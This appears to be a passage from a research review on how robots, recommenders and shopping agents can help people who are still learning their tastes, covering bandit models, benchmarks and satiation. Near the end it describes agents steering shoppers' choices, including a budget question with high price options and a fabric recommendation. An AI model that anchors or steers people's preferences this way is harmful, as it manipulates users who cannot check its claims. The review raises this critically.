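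But their suggestions reveal every reward to the robot. The person suggests the arm the robot just pulled if it gave a reward of 1, and another arm if it gave 0. The robot can therefore run the best standard bandit algorithm, using the person only as a sensor. According to Proposition 5, the pair can then match the lowest regret possible in a standard bandit. A greedy person's suggestions reveal much less. If an arm has given 1 in nine tries out of ten and then gives 0, it probably remains their favourite, so they suggest it again and the robot never learns about the 0.

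Chan and colleagues checked this in simulated games with four arms and 50 rounds. They drew each arm's chance of giving a reward of 1 at random between 0 and 1. For each type of simulated person, they trained a neural network to act as the robot. Training used the rewards, but during play the network saw only the person's suggestions and its own pulls. The win-stay, lose-shift strategy had a regret of 3.5 with the robot's help. The best unassisted strategy, the Gittins index (an optimal rule for a closely related problem), had a regret of 3.2. Chan and colleagues attributed the remaining gap to imperfect training.

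The person doesn't have to try to choose well. If they suggest arm 1 after every reward of 1 and arm 0 after every reward of 0, their suggestions tell the robot what each reward was, and the robot can do equally well. The robot could get the same information by asking the person to rate each round, if they would answer honestly, but the assistive bandit is meant for cases where the robot gets only requests.

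Proposition 6 says how much the suggestions have to reveal. If the robot picks a wrong arm with probability at most f, out of N arms, then the suggestions must carry at least this much information about which arm is best:

information ≥ (1 − f) × log₂ N − 1 bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. For a robot to be right 90% of the time with 16 arms, the person's suggestions must carry at least 2.6 bits. This bound applies to every robot, but it is loose, especially when there are few arms. With four arms it is only 0.8 bits, although identifying one arm out of four takes 2. The information also has to come from the person's own experience, so if a robot keeps the person from trying enough arms, it can't make up for that by inference. In the simulations, people who chose less randomly were easier to help, and regret with help tended to be lower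 when a person's first five suggestions carried more information about the best arm (a correlation of −0.82).

Win-stay, lose-shift works well largely because the robot can overrule the person's choices. Chan and colleagues also tried a version where the two take turns, and one where the robot must either pull an arm itself or let the person pull one. In both, the person's choices take effect, so a bad choice lowers the reward even if it is informative. Win-stay, lose-shift lost much of its advantage in these versions.

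### The cost of the wrong model

The robots in these simulations did well partly because they had trained with the type of person they were helping. Chan and colleagues also paired each robot with the other types. An epsilon-greedy person suggests the arm with the best average so far 90% of the time and a random arm otherwise. With Thompson sampling, the person suggests each arm as often as they believe it to be the best. The upper credible limit strategy adds a bonus to arms whose rewards are uncertain, and researchers have used it to model how people play bandits. The table shows the change in total reward over 50 rounds, compared with the person playing alone.

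| Simulated person | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes epsilon-greedy | Robot assumes an informed person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |
| Informed, with slips | +1.46 | +0.24 | +1.46 |

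When the robot assumes that an epsilon-greedy person already knows what they like, a gain of 2.13 becomes a loss of 3.95, and the person would be better off without the robot. The same assumption harms every other kind of learner except the upper credible limit type, who still gains, but less than they could have. People who follow the Gittins index already play almost perfectly, so an imperfectly trained robot can only make their results worse.

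A robot that doesn't know how a person learns should probably assume they are epsilon-greedy, since this helped every type except the Gittins players. But the epsilon-greedy person gained only from a robot with the right model, and lost about 2.2 with robots built for Thompson sampling or the upper credible limit. The robot built for the Gittins index, which assumes a near-perfect learner, lowered the reward of five of the six types. So the robot needs some idea of how the person learns, beyond the fact that they are learning.

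A robot with the wrong model of a person can become less accurate by watching them. In a separate test, Chan and colleagues had an observer estimate the arms' payoffs after watching just five choices. When the observer wrongly assumed that an epsilon-greedy learner already knew the payoffs, it rated the true payoffs as less likely than it had before watching.

The benefit of the right model is easiest to see in the version where the robot must either act or hand over the round. There, the robot learns about the person's preferences only by giving up a turn. Chan and colleagues trained one robot for a person who was still learning. It first pulled the arms about equally often, which gave the person a fair sample of each. Then it handed over and watched what they chose. Finally, it took over again and pulled the arm it had identified as the best. Chan and colleagues call these phases explore,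 observe and exploit. The robot trained for an informed person skipped the first phase, because that person had nothing to learn. A music service that followed this pattern would play a new listener a broad sample, let them choose for a while, and only then settle on what they seem to like.

A robot that knows a person's bias exactly may still not help them much. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) simulated a person who was too cautious about risk and gave the robot the exact formula for their bias. The robot could see which class of reward each pull gave, but not how much the person valued it. Over 300 rounds in a game that favoured risk, the robot raised the person's average return from 81.98 to 84.12. The gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.058), and the return was still far below the 100.44 that an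 unbiased learner earned. In a game that favoured caution, the robot lowered the return from 161.41 to 159.18, because the bias had been helping.

### What a learner reveals that an expert does not

Giles and Chan moved from bandits to tasks that take several steps, where the person may also have to learn what their actions do. Their observer doesn't help. It watches a series of demonstrations and tries to infer the reward function by a version of Bayes's rule:

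new belief in R ∝ old belief in R × P(this demonstration, given R and all earlier demonstrations)

The standard method ignores earlier demonstrations when it estimates how likely the next one is, because it assumes that an expert with a given reward function behaves the same way every time. In Giles and Chan's method, the observer keeps a simulated learner for each candidate reward function. After each demonstration, it works out how likely each simulated learner was to behave as the person did, and updates its beliefs about the candidates. The observer sees what happened to the person but not how much they enjoyed it, so it calculates the rewards they would have received under each candidate. Each simulated learner then learns from its own candidate's rewards before the next demonstration.

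Their simplest example has two buttons. The first gives an apple with probability 1 − ε and a banana with probability ε, and the second does the reverse. The observer wants to know which fruit the person likes. Suppose the liked fruit is worth 1, the disliked one is worth −1, and β in the Boltzmann rule is 2. The person starts by valuing both buttons at 0, then values a button at the worth of the first fruit it gives. Their first press is random, so the observer learns nothing from it. Suppose they press the first button and get an apple. An apple lover now values that button at 1 and presses it again with probability 0.88, while a banana lover values it at −1 and presses it again with probability 0.12. If the person presses it again, an observer who began with even odds is 88% sure that they like apples.

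This works for any value of ε, because the observer sees which fruit came out. An expert's choices, however, depend heavily on ε. When ε is 0.1, an expert who likes apples presses the first button 96% of the time, so the observer learns more from one press than from the learner's two. When ε is 0.4, the choice of button matters less and the figure falls to 69%. Even if the expert presses the first button twice, the observer is only 83% sure that they like apples. When ε is 0.5, both buttons are equally good, so the expert presses at random and the observer learns nothing. Learners still react to the fruit they get, so the observer can still infer which one they like.

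Giles and Chan then built a task in which experts with four different reward functions behave identically. The observer learned nothing about which function was right from 500 expert demonstrations, but it eventually identified the right one with certainty by watching a learner who chose fairly reliably (β = 5).

The results were more mixed in a gridworld, a five-by-five board where the person moves between squares but sometimes slips sideways. Two squares each gave a reward from 0 to 4, so there were 25 possible reward functions, and the observer initially gave each a 4% probability. Learners could reveal more than experts when choices were fairly random (β = 2), but experts revealed more when choices were reliable (β = 10).

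The observer also did poorly when it treated a learner as an expert or an expert as a learner, assigning the true reward function a probability barely above 4% after 181 demonstrations. Getting the details of the learning wrong mattered less. One setting controlled how much the simulated learners relied on the full results of an attempt rather than on their existing estimates. When a learner's setting was in the middle of its range, the observer could assume the wrong value across most of that range and still assign the true reward function a probability of at least 20%. This is more encouraging than Chan and colleagues' table, but the task was easier because these learners all belonged to one family and differed from each other much less than win-stay, lose-shift differs from Thompson sampling.

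An observer that assumed a learner was an expert made its worst errors at the start and improved as the learner came to behave like an expert. Researchers often let people practise before recording their demonstrations, and Giles and Chan see this result as a reason to do so. That reason holds only if the observer can't model learning, because an observer that can may lose useful evidence when researchers discard the practice. For one kind of learner, the early attempts were the most informative, because the learner had few past experiences that could explain each change in behaviour.

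Giles and Chan attribute the learner's advantage to the range of things a learner tries. An expert keeps demonstrating the best way to do a task, which reveals little about the options they avoid. A learner tries many options and shows by their next move how they liked each. In randomly generated tasks, a single demonstration from a learner revealed less than one from an expert, but a series revealed more.

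The same logic is clearest in a bandit problem. Suppose three arms pay 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on average. An expert pulls the first arm every time, which shows that it is the best but not by how much. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, point out that an observer can learn about the gaps from how long a learner keeps trying each arm. A good learner drops the 0.1 arm quickly but needs longer to be sure that 0.5 is worse than 0.8. With typical algorithms, the number of times a learner tries a worse arm is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its gap from the best arm, so the learner tries the 0.5 arm about five times as often as the 0.1 arm.

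But a person who learns efficiently tries bad arms rarely and so reveals little about them. Guo and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, an observer's average error in estimating a bad arm's payoff is at least

(1/16) × 1/√(expected number of times the learner tries that arm)

for an arm the learner expects to try at least once. To halve this minimum error, the learner has to try the arm four times as often. If the tries grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as they do for the best learners, this means going from 100 rounds to 100 million. A generous observer might wish the learner were worse at the game.

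The observer also has to know how the learner makes decisions. Guo and colleagues give the example of someone who tries arms at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commits to the one that did best. The observer learns which arm did best but not how close the others came, because the person spends the same time on a losing arm however good it was. Other researchers assume that the learner improves in a particular way. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees a sequence of the learner's policies and infers the reward function from how they change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) instead estimates each policy from the learner's behaviour, and tests the method on simple simulated motion-planning problems.

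Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, chose a different target. Instead of the true rewards, they try to recover what the learner currently believes about them. They study learners who pick arms at random, with odds that depend on how good each arm seems and how uncertain the learner is about it:

P(arm a chosen) = v((estimate for a − κ) / uncertainty about a)

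The curve v rises from 0 to 1, and κ is a constant, the same for every arm, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this model, the learner's uncertainty about each arm depends on how often it has tried that arm, not on the rewards it received. The observer can therefore calculate the uncertainty without seeing any rewards, provided it knows how uncertain the learner was at first and how noisy the rewards are. It then inverts the curve to get each estimate shifted by the unknown κ, which cancels when it subtracts one estimate from another.

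Suppose v is the cumulative normal curve and the learner has an uncertainty of 0.2 about each of two arms. If they choose the first arm 70% of the time, they believe it is better by about 0.21. An observer who misjudges the 70% as 69% gets 0.20, which is nearly the same. If they choose it 99.9% of the time, the believed gap is 1.24, but an observer who misjudges this as 99% gets 0.93. As the learner settles on a favourite, small errors in the observed choice rate cause large errors in the estimated gap. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the learner is still exploring. Their tests, too, use simulated data.

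Knowing a person's mistaken belief may be as useful to a robot helping them as knowing the true reward. The greedy person in the earlier example believes that the new arm gives a reward of 0. If the robot could infer that belief, it could see from its own record that the belief rests on a single pull, and that one or two more pulls would be an easy way to check it.

### Tests with real people

Chan and colleagues, and Giles and Chan, simulated every person in these experiments, so both pairs of results depend on how closely real people resemble the simulated learners. The most similar tests with real people each change an important part of the problem.

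Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, reversed the roles. The software saw the rewards and suggested an arm, and the person made the final choice. Their 52 online participants played slot machines with six arms for 30 rounds, alone and with four different helpers. People playing alone had an average regret of 23. The best helper, an algorithm that explored early and became greedy towards the end, had a regret of 22 on its own and was the only one that improved people's results. An otherwise identical version that did not become greedier scored 23 on its own, but people did 6 points worse with it. Another helper scored 36 on its own, but people did about as well with it as with the version that scored 23.

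People switched to the suggested arm only about once in 30 rounds, but suggestions seemed to change what they chose later. Without help, people took 5.4 pulls on average to reach an arm that the best helper would have suggested, compared with fewer than 2 when they could see its suggestions. Chan and colleagues' simulated people always use the same rule to turn experience into suggestions. If real people change their rule after working with a helper, a robot that learned the old rule will have the wrong model of them.

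The participants also learned in different ways. Pandya and colleagues sorted them by eye into 21 who explored first and then settled, and 31 who kept exploring at the same rate. In the first group, 57% got their best score with the helper that also explored and then settled. In the second group, only 16% did, while 39% scored best with a simple epsilon-greedy helper. However, the second group's average regret was about the same with either helper, so matching the helper to the person may matter less than these percentages suggest.

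In Bıyık, Lalitha and colleagues' *Partner-Aware Algorithms in Decentralized Cooperative Bandit Teams* (2021), the robot had to learn from the person's choices. Fifty-eight people stacked burgers with a robot, five of them in a laboratory and the rest online. For each burger, the person decided whether the patty or the cheese went first, and the robot chose between tomato and lettuce for the next layer, without either knowing the other's choice. The person saw whether each customer was satisfied, but the robot saw only half of the satisfied customers and treated the rest as unsatisfied. One version of the robot looked for the best burger as if it controlled every layer. The other predicted the person's next choice from their last two and picked the ingredient that went best with it.

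The robot that followed the person had a regret of 2.7 over 20 burgers, against 3.6 for the other robot, and satisfied 13.5 customers instead of 12.7. People said the other robot insisted more on bad burgers, and they tended to find it more annoying. It would keep trying to make a burger it had little information about while the person tried to make a different one, and neither burger got made. The same could happen with any robot that explores on a person's behalf, though the burger problem differs in that the robot couldn't overrule the person and could see some of the rewards for itself.

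Some research studies people who are learning about something other than their tastes. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) models how a person comes to understand a robot they are steering by remote control, so that the robot can act in ways that teach them faster. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) uses records of liver transplants to infer how doctors' views about who should get an organ changed over the years. The records include the patients, the organs and the decisions, but not the doctors' beliefs, so no one can check the inferred beliefs against the true ones.

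Researchers who test a robot on real people's tastes face the same problem, because nobody knows how much a person would have liked the things they never tried. They could avoid it by, for example, adding a robot to Delaney and colleagues' fruit game. The software assigns the tastes that players discover, so researchers could measure regret exactly, while the robot would have to infer those tastes from what players ask for.

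## Recommenders and conversational agents for users with unformed preferences

The robot in the assistive bandit can make a person try something new, but a music service can't, because the listener can skip the song. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a recommender with this limit. Each round, the system recommends an item and the user accepts or rejects it. If the user accepts, they find out how much they enjoy it, but the system learns only that they accepted. Each arm stands for a type of item, such as jazz songs, so the system can recommend it many times without repeating a song.

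### Giving experience before trusting the answers

The user keeps an average of how much they have enjoyed each type, with a margin of error around it:

margin for type i = √(2α · ln(ρ · total acceptances) / acceptances of type i)

The user rejects a recommendation only if some other type is clearly better, meaning the bottom of that type's range is at or above the top of the recommended type's range. A larger α gives wider margins, so the user accepts more recommendations. The setting ρ can vary over time, for example as the user comes to trust the system.

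Suppose α and ρ are both 1, and a listener has heard one jazz song and one metal song. Each margin is about 1.2, so the listener rejects jazz if the metal song was better by at least about 2.4. If jazz is better by 0.5 on average, and their enjoyment of songs within a genre varies with a standard deviation of 1, they wrongly reject jazz about 2% of the time. After 500 songs of each, the margins are about 0.17, and the chance of this mistake is practically zero. An early rejection is therefore much weaker evidence that the listener likes jazz less than a late one is. Rejecting a genre early also slows the listener's learning, because they learn nothing from a song they skip.

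Yao and colleagues designed an algorithm with two phases. In the first, the system mostly recommends one type until the user rejects it, then moves on to the next. Once the user has rejected every type, it starts again with all of them. This phase aims to give the user experience while keeping rejections few, so the system doesn't rule out any type yet. In the second phase, the system recommends whichever remaining type the user has accepted least often, and permanently drops a type the first time the user rejects it, until only one is left as its answer.

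With K types, the first phase lasts until the user has accepted about this many recommendations, where ρ₀ is the lowest value ρ can take:

(1/ρ₀) × (2K/δ)^(1/α)

The algorithm then finds the best type with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For five types, with α and ρ₀ equal to 1, the first phase needs 100 acceptances when δ is 10%, 1,000 when it is 1%, and 10,000 when it is 0.1%. In the ordinary version of this problem, where the system observes how much the user enjoyed each item, the number of recommendations grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so each tenfold cut in δ adds roughly the same number.

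The system does so much worse because it relies on the user's own margins of error. With α = 1, the chance that a margin misses the true average shrinks only in proportion to the number of items the user has accepted, and the system can't tell whether the user nearly accepted an item they rejected. Yao and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better in general. They constructed two users who have different favourites but are likely enough to give the same series of answers that a system can't reliably tell them apart after too few acceptances.

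They also ran simulations on 1,000 random problems. With five types and δ at 1%, the two-phase algorithm always found the best type, after 940 recommendations on average. A leading algorithm for the ordinary problem, which assumes answers don't change with experience, took 1,153 recommendations and was right 96% of the time. Recommending types evenly and picking the one with the most acceptances was right 70% of the time.

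In practice, the first phase can often be much shorter than the theory requires. In one test with 20 types and a less exploratory user, the full algorithm took 29,895 song recommendations and was always right. With a shorter first phase, it was right 99.9% of the time but still needed 1,651 recommendations.

### When one experience informs another

The 2021 model treats each type separately, so a listener learns nothing about blues from hearing a hundred jazz records. In *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2022) let the user generalise from one item to another. They describe each item by a list of d features, a, and model the user's enjoyment as a weighted sum of those features, θ\*·a. The user doesn't know the true weights θ\* and chooses using a current estimate, θ_t. Each round, the system offers two items and observes only which one the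 user picks.

The model allows many ways of learning, as long as the user's error stays within a limit that holds with probability 1 − δ:

‖θ_t − θ\*‖ measured by V_t ≤ c · t^γ · g(δ), where V_t = V₀ + sum of a·aᵀ over the items consumed so far

V_t records the user's experience, and V₀ is the part they had before using the system. Measuring the error by V_t gives more weight to mistakes where the user has more experience. If each genre is its own feature, the limit on the error for a genre is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of songs the user has heard in it. Hearing four times as many metal songs therefore halves the limit on the error for metal. A larger γ means the user learns more slowly.

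The user picks the item with the higher score:

score = θ_t·a + β · √(aᵀ V_t⁻¹ a)

The second term depends on how unfamiliar the item is. Suppose a listener has heard 100 jazz songs and 4 metal songs, and estimates their enjoyment at 0.6 for jazz and 0.4 for metal. The square root is 0.1 for jazz and 0.5 for metal. With β = 0, the listener picks jazz. With β = 1, the scores are 0.7 for jazz and 0.9 for metal, so they pick metal out of curiosity. With β = −1, the scores are 0.5 and −0.1, so they stay with jazz out of caution. The listener can switch between curiosity and caution from one round to the next, within limits that also depend on γ.

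If the system has mostly recommended jazz, this listener's low opinion of metal may be wrong, and the hot stove effect can keep both the listener and the system from learning this.

The algorithm in Yao and colleagues' 2022 paper starts with a region containing every set of weights the user might have. Each choice between two items shows which side of a plane the true weights are on, so the system can discard the part of the region on the other side. The system picks pairs whose plane passes through the centre of the region and cuts across a direction in which the weights are still uncertain. If the user knew their own taste, the system could discard half of the region after every choice.

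A user who is still learning may choose wrongly, so the system moves the plane back by a margin that allows for their error. If the user is very inexperienced, the margin becomes so large that their answer is nearly useless. The system then makes no cut and instead offers a pair designed to teach the user. Both items have the same amount of the feature the user knows best and opposite amounts of the feature they know least. For example, a jazz fan who knows nothing about electronic music might get one heavily electronic jazz record and one strictly acoustic one. Whichever they choose, they learn something about how much electronic sound matters to them. After a set number of rounds, the system stops exploring and recommends its best guess.

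Here, regret counts the shortfall of both items on offer. Ignoring logarithms, the total over T rounds grows no faster than

d² × T^(1/2 + γ)

When γ is close to 0, the regret bound grows with T at close to the best possible rate. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies the bound by 10, so the bound on average regret per round falls to a tenth of its earlier value. With γ = 0.2, the same increase multiplies the bound by 25, and the bound on average regret falls only to a quarter. At γ = 0.5, the user's errors need not shrink at all, and the system can't learn what the user likes. Whether a better algorithm exists for values of γ between 0 and 0.5 is an open question.

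Yao and colleagues tested this algorithm only on synthetic data, where it beat three algorithms built for users who know their tastes. One of the three performed much worse when the user started with little experience of some features. The proof also assumes a catalogue with an item near every combination of features, which is more plausible for music than for washing machines.

### Agents that ask, show and explain

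A conversational agent can ask people what they want instead of inferring it from many recommendations, but they may not know. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that shopping agents usually treat customers as experts who could fully describe what they want if pressed. Someone buying their first hiking boots can give a size and a budget, but may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on the sole, which affects where they can safely walk. Asking them what lug depth they prefer won't help until someone explains why it matters.

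Saracay and colleagues borrow a distinction from economics between "search", "experience" and "credence" features. People can usually state a preference about a search feature, such as price, when asked. They need to see examples before they can judge an experience feature, and they need technical knowledge to judge a credence feature, such as the choice between two similar fabrics. Asking people for their preferences therefore works only for search features. For the other two, the agent has to help people form a preference by showing examples or explaining.

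The researchers checked this with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. But the researchers counted any typed answer as a preference. The experiments with keyboards and unpleasant noises showed that people can answer a question without already having a preference, so we can't tell from these figures whether the answers would last.

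CoShop, the benchmark that Saracay and colleagues built on this idea, simulates shoppers for clothes, films and books, with 100 in each category. Each shopper is based on a real person's history, and the target is the last item that person bought or rated at least four stars out of five. The shopper prefers whatever features that item has, but at first knows only a few of these preferences, about 4 out of 37 on average for clothes. After each message from the agent, a language model identifies which features the message mentioned and how. If the agent asked about a search feature, showed an example with an experience feature, or explained a credence feature, the shopper learns their preference for that feature and never forgets or changes it.

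The agent has up to five turns of conversation, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one using only the preferences they have formed. The pair succeeds if the shopper picks the target, so the agent can fail by not finding the target or by leaving the shopper unable to recognise it.

None of the five models tested scored above 56% in any category. GPT-5.2 scored 56% on clothes but only 21% on films and 6% on books. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when the researchers gave it the shopper's full preferences at the start, and 27.6% when it had to learn them through conversation. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with shoppers who could answer any question, and 27.7% with shoppers who needed examples and explanations for some features. Searching the catalogue was therefore a small part of the problem for these two models.

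### Why the agents failed

No agent helped shoppers form more than 54% of their preferences on average. In the typical conversation, no model gave any explanations. Agents asked many questions, but 20% of GPT-5.2's were requests to confirm something the shopper had already said. In one transcript, a shopper wanted a dress without pockets, and GPT-5.2 asked twice whether they really meant none. It used all 20 of its questions before showing any dresses.

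The larger models also ended conversations early. GPT-5.2 stopped after two turns in 37% of conversations and spent more effort searching, but searching longer doesn't help much if the agent doesn't know what to look for. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, typically used all five turns and got the best scores on films (46%) and books (20%). Other models wasted turns recommending products that didn't exist. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in 47% of conversations.

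Even when an agent found the right item, the shopper sometimes picked another one. For clothes, GPT-5.2 included the target among its five recommendations 65% of the time, but shoppers picked it only 56% of the time. Saracay and colleagues repeated the choice with complete product descriptions and shoppers who knew all their preferences. These shoppers were better judges than the agents, choosing the target more often than the agents had ranked it first.

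When the researchers also replaced the agents' descriptions of example products with full catalogue entries, GPT-4.1 mini's overall score rose from 36% to 46%. This may overstate the benefit for real shoppers. A simulated shopper takes in every feature in the entry, and the clothing catalogue has 77 features, but few people would form an opinion on seam type, lining and cuffs after reading one paragraph about a dress.

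Other design choices in the benchmark make agents look worse than they are. Only the exact target counts, although a real shopper might be just as happy with a similar black dress. CoShop also infers what shoppers know from what they bought. A feature counts as a search feature if the shopper chose it more often than its share of the catalogue would predict, and as a credence feature if it is rare in the catalogue or the shopper chose it less often. By this method, a book's author is a credence feature for all 100 readers, so none of them can say whose book they want until the agent explains. The sweater study supports the idea that people need different kinds of help, but it doesn't validate CoShop's method of deciding who needs which kind.

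Examples also give users less direct experience in CoShop than in the models of Yao and colleagues. The listener in those models hears the song before judging it, while the CoShop shopper only reads about the boots. Reading can make the shopper realise that width matters, but they still have to try the boots on to find out whether they fit.

### Wanting something after hearing about it

*ACCORD* (2026) presents a benchmark that covers more ways for a preference to come up in conversation. Its agents shop from a catalogue of about 1.2 million products, or make travel bookings with about 14 options for each. It has 100 simulated users for each task, with four kinds of preference:

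- The user has a firm requirement they haven't mentioned, such as their shoe size. The agent gets no credit for this preference if it fails to meet it.
- The user wants something but is flexible. Failing to provide it still earns part of the credit, between 0.3 and 0.7 out of 1 for travel.
- The user wants something that isn't available, such as strawberry protein powder, and will accept vanilla once the agent tells them. The agent gets full credit for the substitute.
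- The user wants a feature only after the agent mentions it. A runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates in shoes might want them after seeing a pair that has them. The benchmark calls this a triggered preference.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude did best overall, but it satisfied every preference in only 26% of shopping tasks and 21% of travel tasks with the standard prompt. The table shows Claude's average credit, out of 1, for each kind of preference in the tasks it completed.

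| Preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Firm but unmentioned | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unavailable | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The scores for flexible preferences are high partly because agents get credit even when they fail. In the shopping tasks, every model did worst on triggered preferences. *ACCORD* calls them the hardest in travel too, but Claude and DeepSeek did worse on unavailable preferences there. Agents may satisfy more triggered preferences in travel by luck. The one option that meets all the user's other preferences also has the triggered feature, so an agent that books it gets credit even if it never mentioned the feature.

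Asking more questions doesn't solve this problem. If the agent asks whether the runner wants any special features, the simulated user reveals nothing. The agent has to name the carbon-fibre plates. The researchers also tried a prompt that made agents state at each step whether they were unsure about a preference, and talk to the user if they were or act if they weren't. This changed GPT's and Claude's overall scores by less than 0.03. Llama talked so much that it completed only 23% of its travel tasks, down from 96%.

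The scoring counts a triggered preference even if the agent never triggers it, so a runner who buys ordinary shoes, never hears of carbon-fibre plates and goes home happy still lowers the agent's score. This makes sense if the runner has an undiscovered preference for the plates and would be better off with them, but less sense if the agent would have created the desire by mentioning them, as in upselling.

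### Helping people decide without deciding for them

An agent that explains the options can also steer the choice. In one CoShop transcript, a simulated shopper asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to explain several fabrics and recommend one. Claude recommended cotton or a stretch fabric, and the shopper decided on cotton. The benchmark counts this as progress because the target dress was cotton, but a real shopper might have chosen cotton only because Claude had just recommended it.

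Saracay and colleagues write about constructing preferences, but in CoShop the target item fixes each shopper's preferences before the conversation starts, so the agent can affect only which ones the shopper becomes aware of. ACCORD also specifies its triggered preferences in advance. Both benchmarks therefore simulate people who discover their preferences, and neither can penalise an agent for changing them.

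Saracay and colleagues accept that agents help form users' preferences and see this as part of the job. They argue that a buyer who doesn't hear about an important feature from the agent may learn about it from a bad purchase. This is a good reason to tell a new hiker about lug depth, but not a reason to say which depth is best.

An agent's questions can also influence a user's preferences. GPT-5.2 asked one simulated shopper whether they wanted to stay under $75, $150 or $250. The shopper's budget was $40. The simulated budget was fixed, but a real shopper's might have changed. In the keyboard experiment, the prices people were willing to pay rose with a number they knew had nothing to do with the product. An agent's suggested prices look relevant, so they could have a stronger effect.

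The objection is strongest where the person knows least. Yao and colleagues contrast their 2021 recommender with systems that have more information than their users and disclose it selectively to influence them. Their recommender has less information than the user about what the user enjoys, and it is designed to find the best item, which is also the user's goal. An agent that explains fabrics has more information than the shopper, who can't easily check its explanations, and the shop may have its own reasons to prefer one answer. Economists have long worried about this problem. Saracay and colleagues cite a 1973 paper about fraud as one of their sources for the idea of credence features.

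An agent can reduce the risk by separating explanation from recommendation. In another transcript, GPT-5.2 described cotton poplin as crisp and good at holding its shape, but likely to wrinkle. A shopper can use that description to decide for themselves. Researchers could measure the effect of a recommendation by giving some people only the explanation and others the same explanation followed by praise for a randomly chosen fabric. If people tend to choose whichever fabric the agent praised, the agent is doing more than helping them discover what they like.

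### How well simulated users stand in for people

Scores in CoShop don't give a reliable upper or lower limit on how well agents would do with real people, because its simulated shoppers are easier to help in some ways and harder in others. Saracay and colleagues argue that the simulated shoppers are easier to help, because one mention is enough to form a preference and the preference never changes. On that view, agents that fail in CoShop would do even worse in a real shop. But a real customer can volunteer a preference, settle for a similar item, or name an author without help.

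The simulators also make mistakes. In CoShop, the model that interprets agents' messages handled only 74% of questions correctly when checked. In ACCORD, when the agent named the right feature, as the benchmark requires, the simulated user revealed the triggered preference only 75% to 78% of the time. ACCORD's simulator failures can explain some of the low scores for triggered preferences, but not a score as low as 0.23.

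*ACCORD* warns that real users are noisier than simulated ones, and that better scores may not make them more satisfied. It cites a 2026 study by Seshadri and colleagues whose title calls simulated users "unreliable proxies for human users". However, according to Saracay and colleagues, Kim and colleagues trained agents with simulated users who discover what they want during a conversation, and real users were more satisfied with these agents. Satisfaction is a better test than a simulated score, but users can also be satisfied when an agent has steered their preferences.

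## Satiation, and liking that grows with exposure

The simulated shoppers in CoShop never change a preference once they have formed it. Real people do, often because they use the thing they chose. One listener might play a new favourite song all week and end up unable to stand it, while another finds the same song odd at first and likes it after hearing it more. A music service has to tell these two apart, because the first listener needs a break from the song and the second needs to hear it again.

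### How enjoyment falls and recovers

Psychologists call the fall in enjoyment with repetition hedonic decline. In a review of the evidence, *Desire over Time*, Redden (2015) finds that nearly everyone satiates on nearly every experience at high levels of repetition. A full stomach can't fully explain this, even for food, because liking can drop within a couple of minutes, too fast for digestion, and a new food can make someone who feels full salivate again. In the standard experiment, people rate several foods, eat one until they want to stop, and then rate them all again. Liking falls much more for the food they ate than for the others, although it also falls for foods with the same flavour or texture. An hour later, the effect has hardly faded.

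Recovery times vary widely. People who ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks didn't tire of it. But people who heard the chorus of their favourite song 20 times seemed to have recovered little after three weeks, so no single waiting time would suit both.

Satiation also depends on how people think about what they have had, which a play count doesn't measure. In one of Redden's experiments, everyone ate the same jellybeans, but people who saw labels such as "cherry" and "lemon" tired of them more slowly than people who saw only "jellybean". People with amnesia satiate less, presumably because they don't remember the last helping. In another experiment, everyone looked at a beach photo for five minutes, and then some answered on a scale that made their exposure seem high. Those people enjoyed the photo less the next time.

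People also differ in how quickly their enjoyment fades. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* (2022) finds that some people's enjoyment stays flat, some people's declines steadily, and some people's drops quickly. It also finds that a person's pattern for one thing predicts their pattern for another, so a service could estimate how fast a listener will tire of a new song from how fast they tired of old ones.

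People who tire of a product tend to switch to another, which marketing researchers call variety seeking. *Models for Dynamic User Preferences and Their Applications* (Kapoor, 2013) describes Leigh McAlister's model of soft drink choices. In the model, each drink adds to a person's store of its attributes, such as sweetness, and the store runs down as they forget. The person wants to keep each attribute near an ideal level, so a sweet drink makes other sweet drinks less appealing for a while, whatever the brand.

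Switching is a poor measure of satiation, though, because people predict their own satiation badly. Redden cites a study in which people expected a weekly snack to become much duller than it did. People also underestimate satiation. Breaks in a massage keep it enjoyable for longer, but people choosing beforehand preferred no breaks. A learner that treats every switch as a sign of satiation and every repeat as lasting enjoyment will learn these mistakes along with the person's tastes.

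### When repetition increases liking

In 1968, the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that people come to like things just by encountering them repeatedly, which he called the mere exposure effect. In a 1989 meta-analysis, Robert Bornstein found an overall correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, so exposure accounted for about 7% of the variation in liking.

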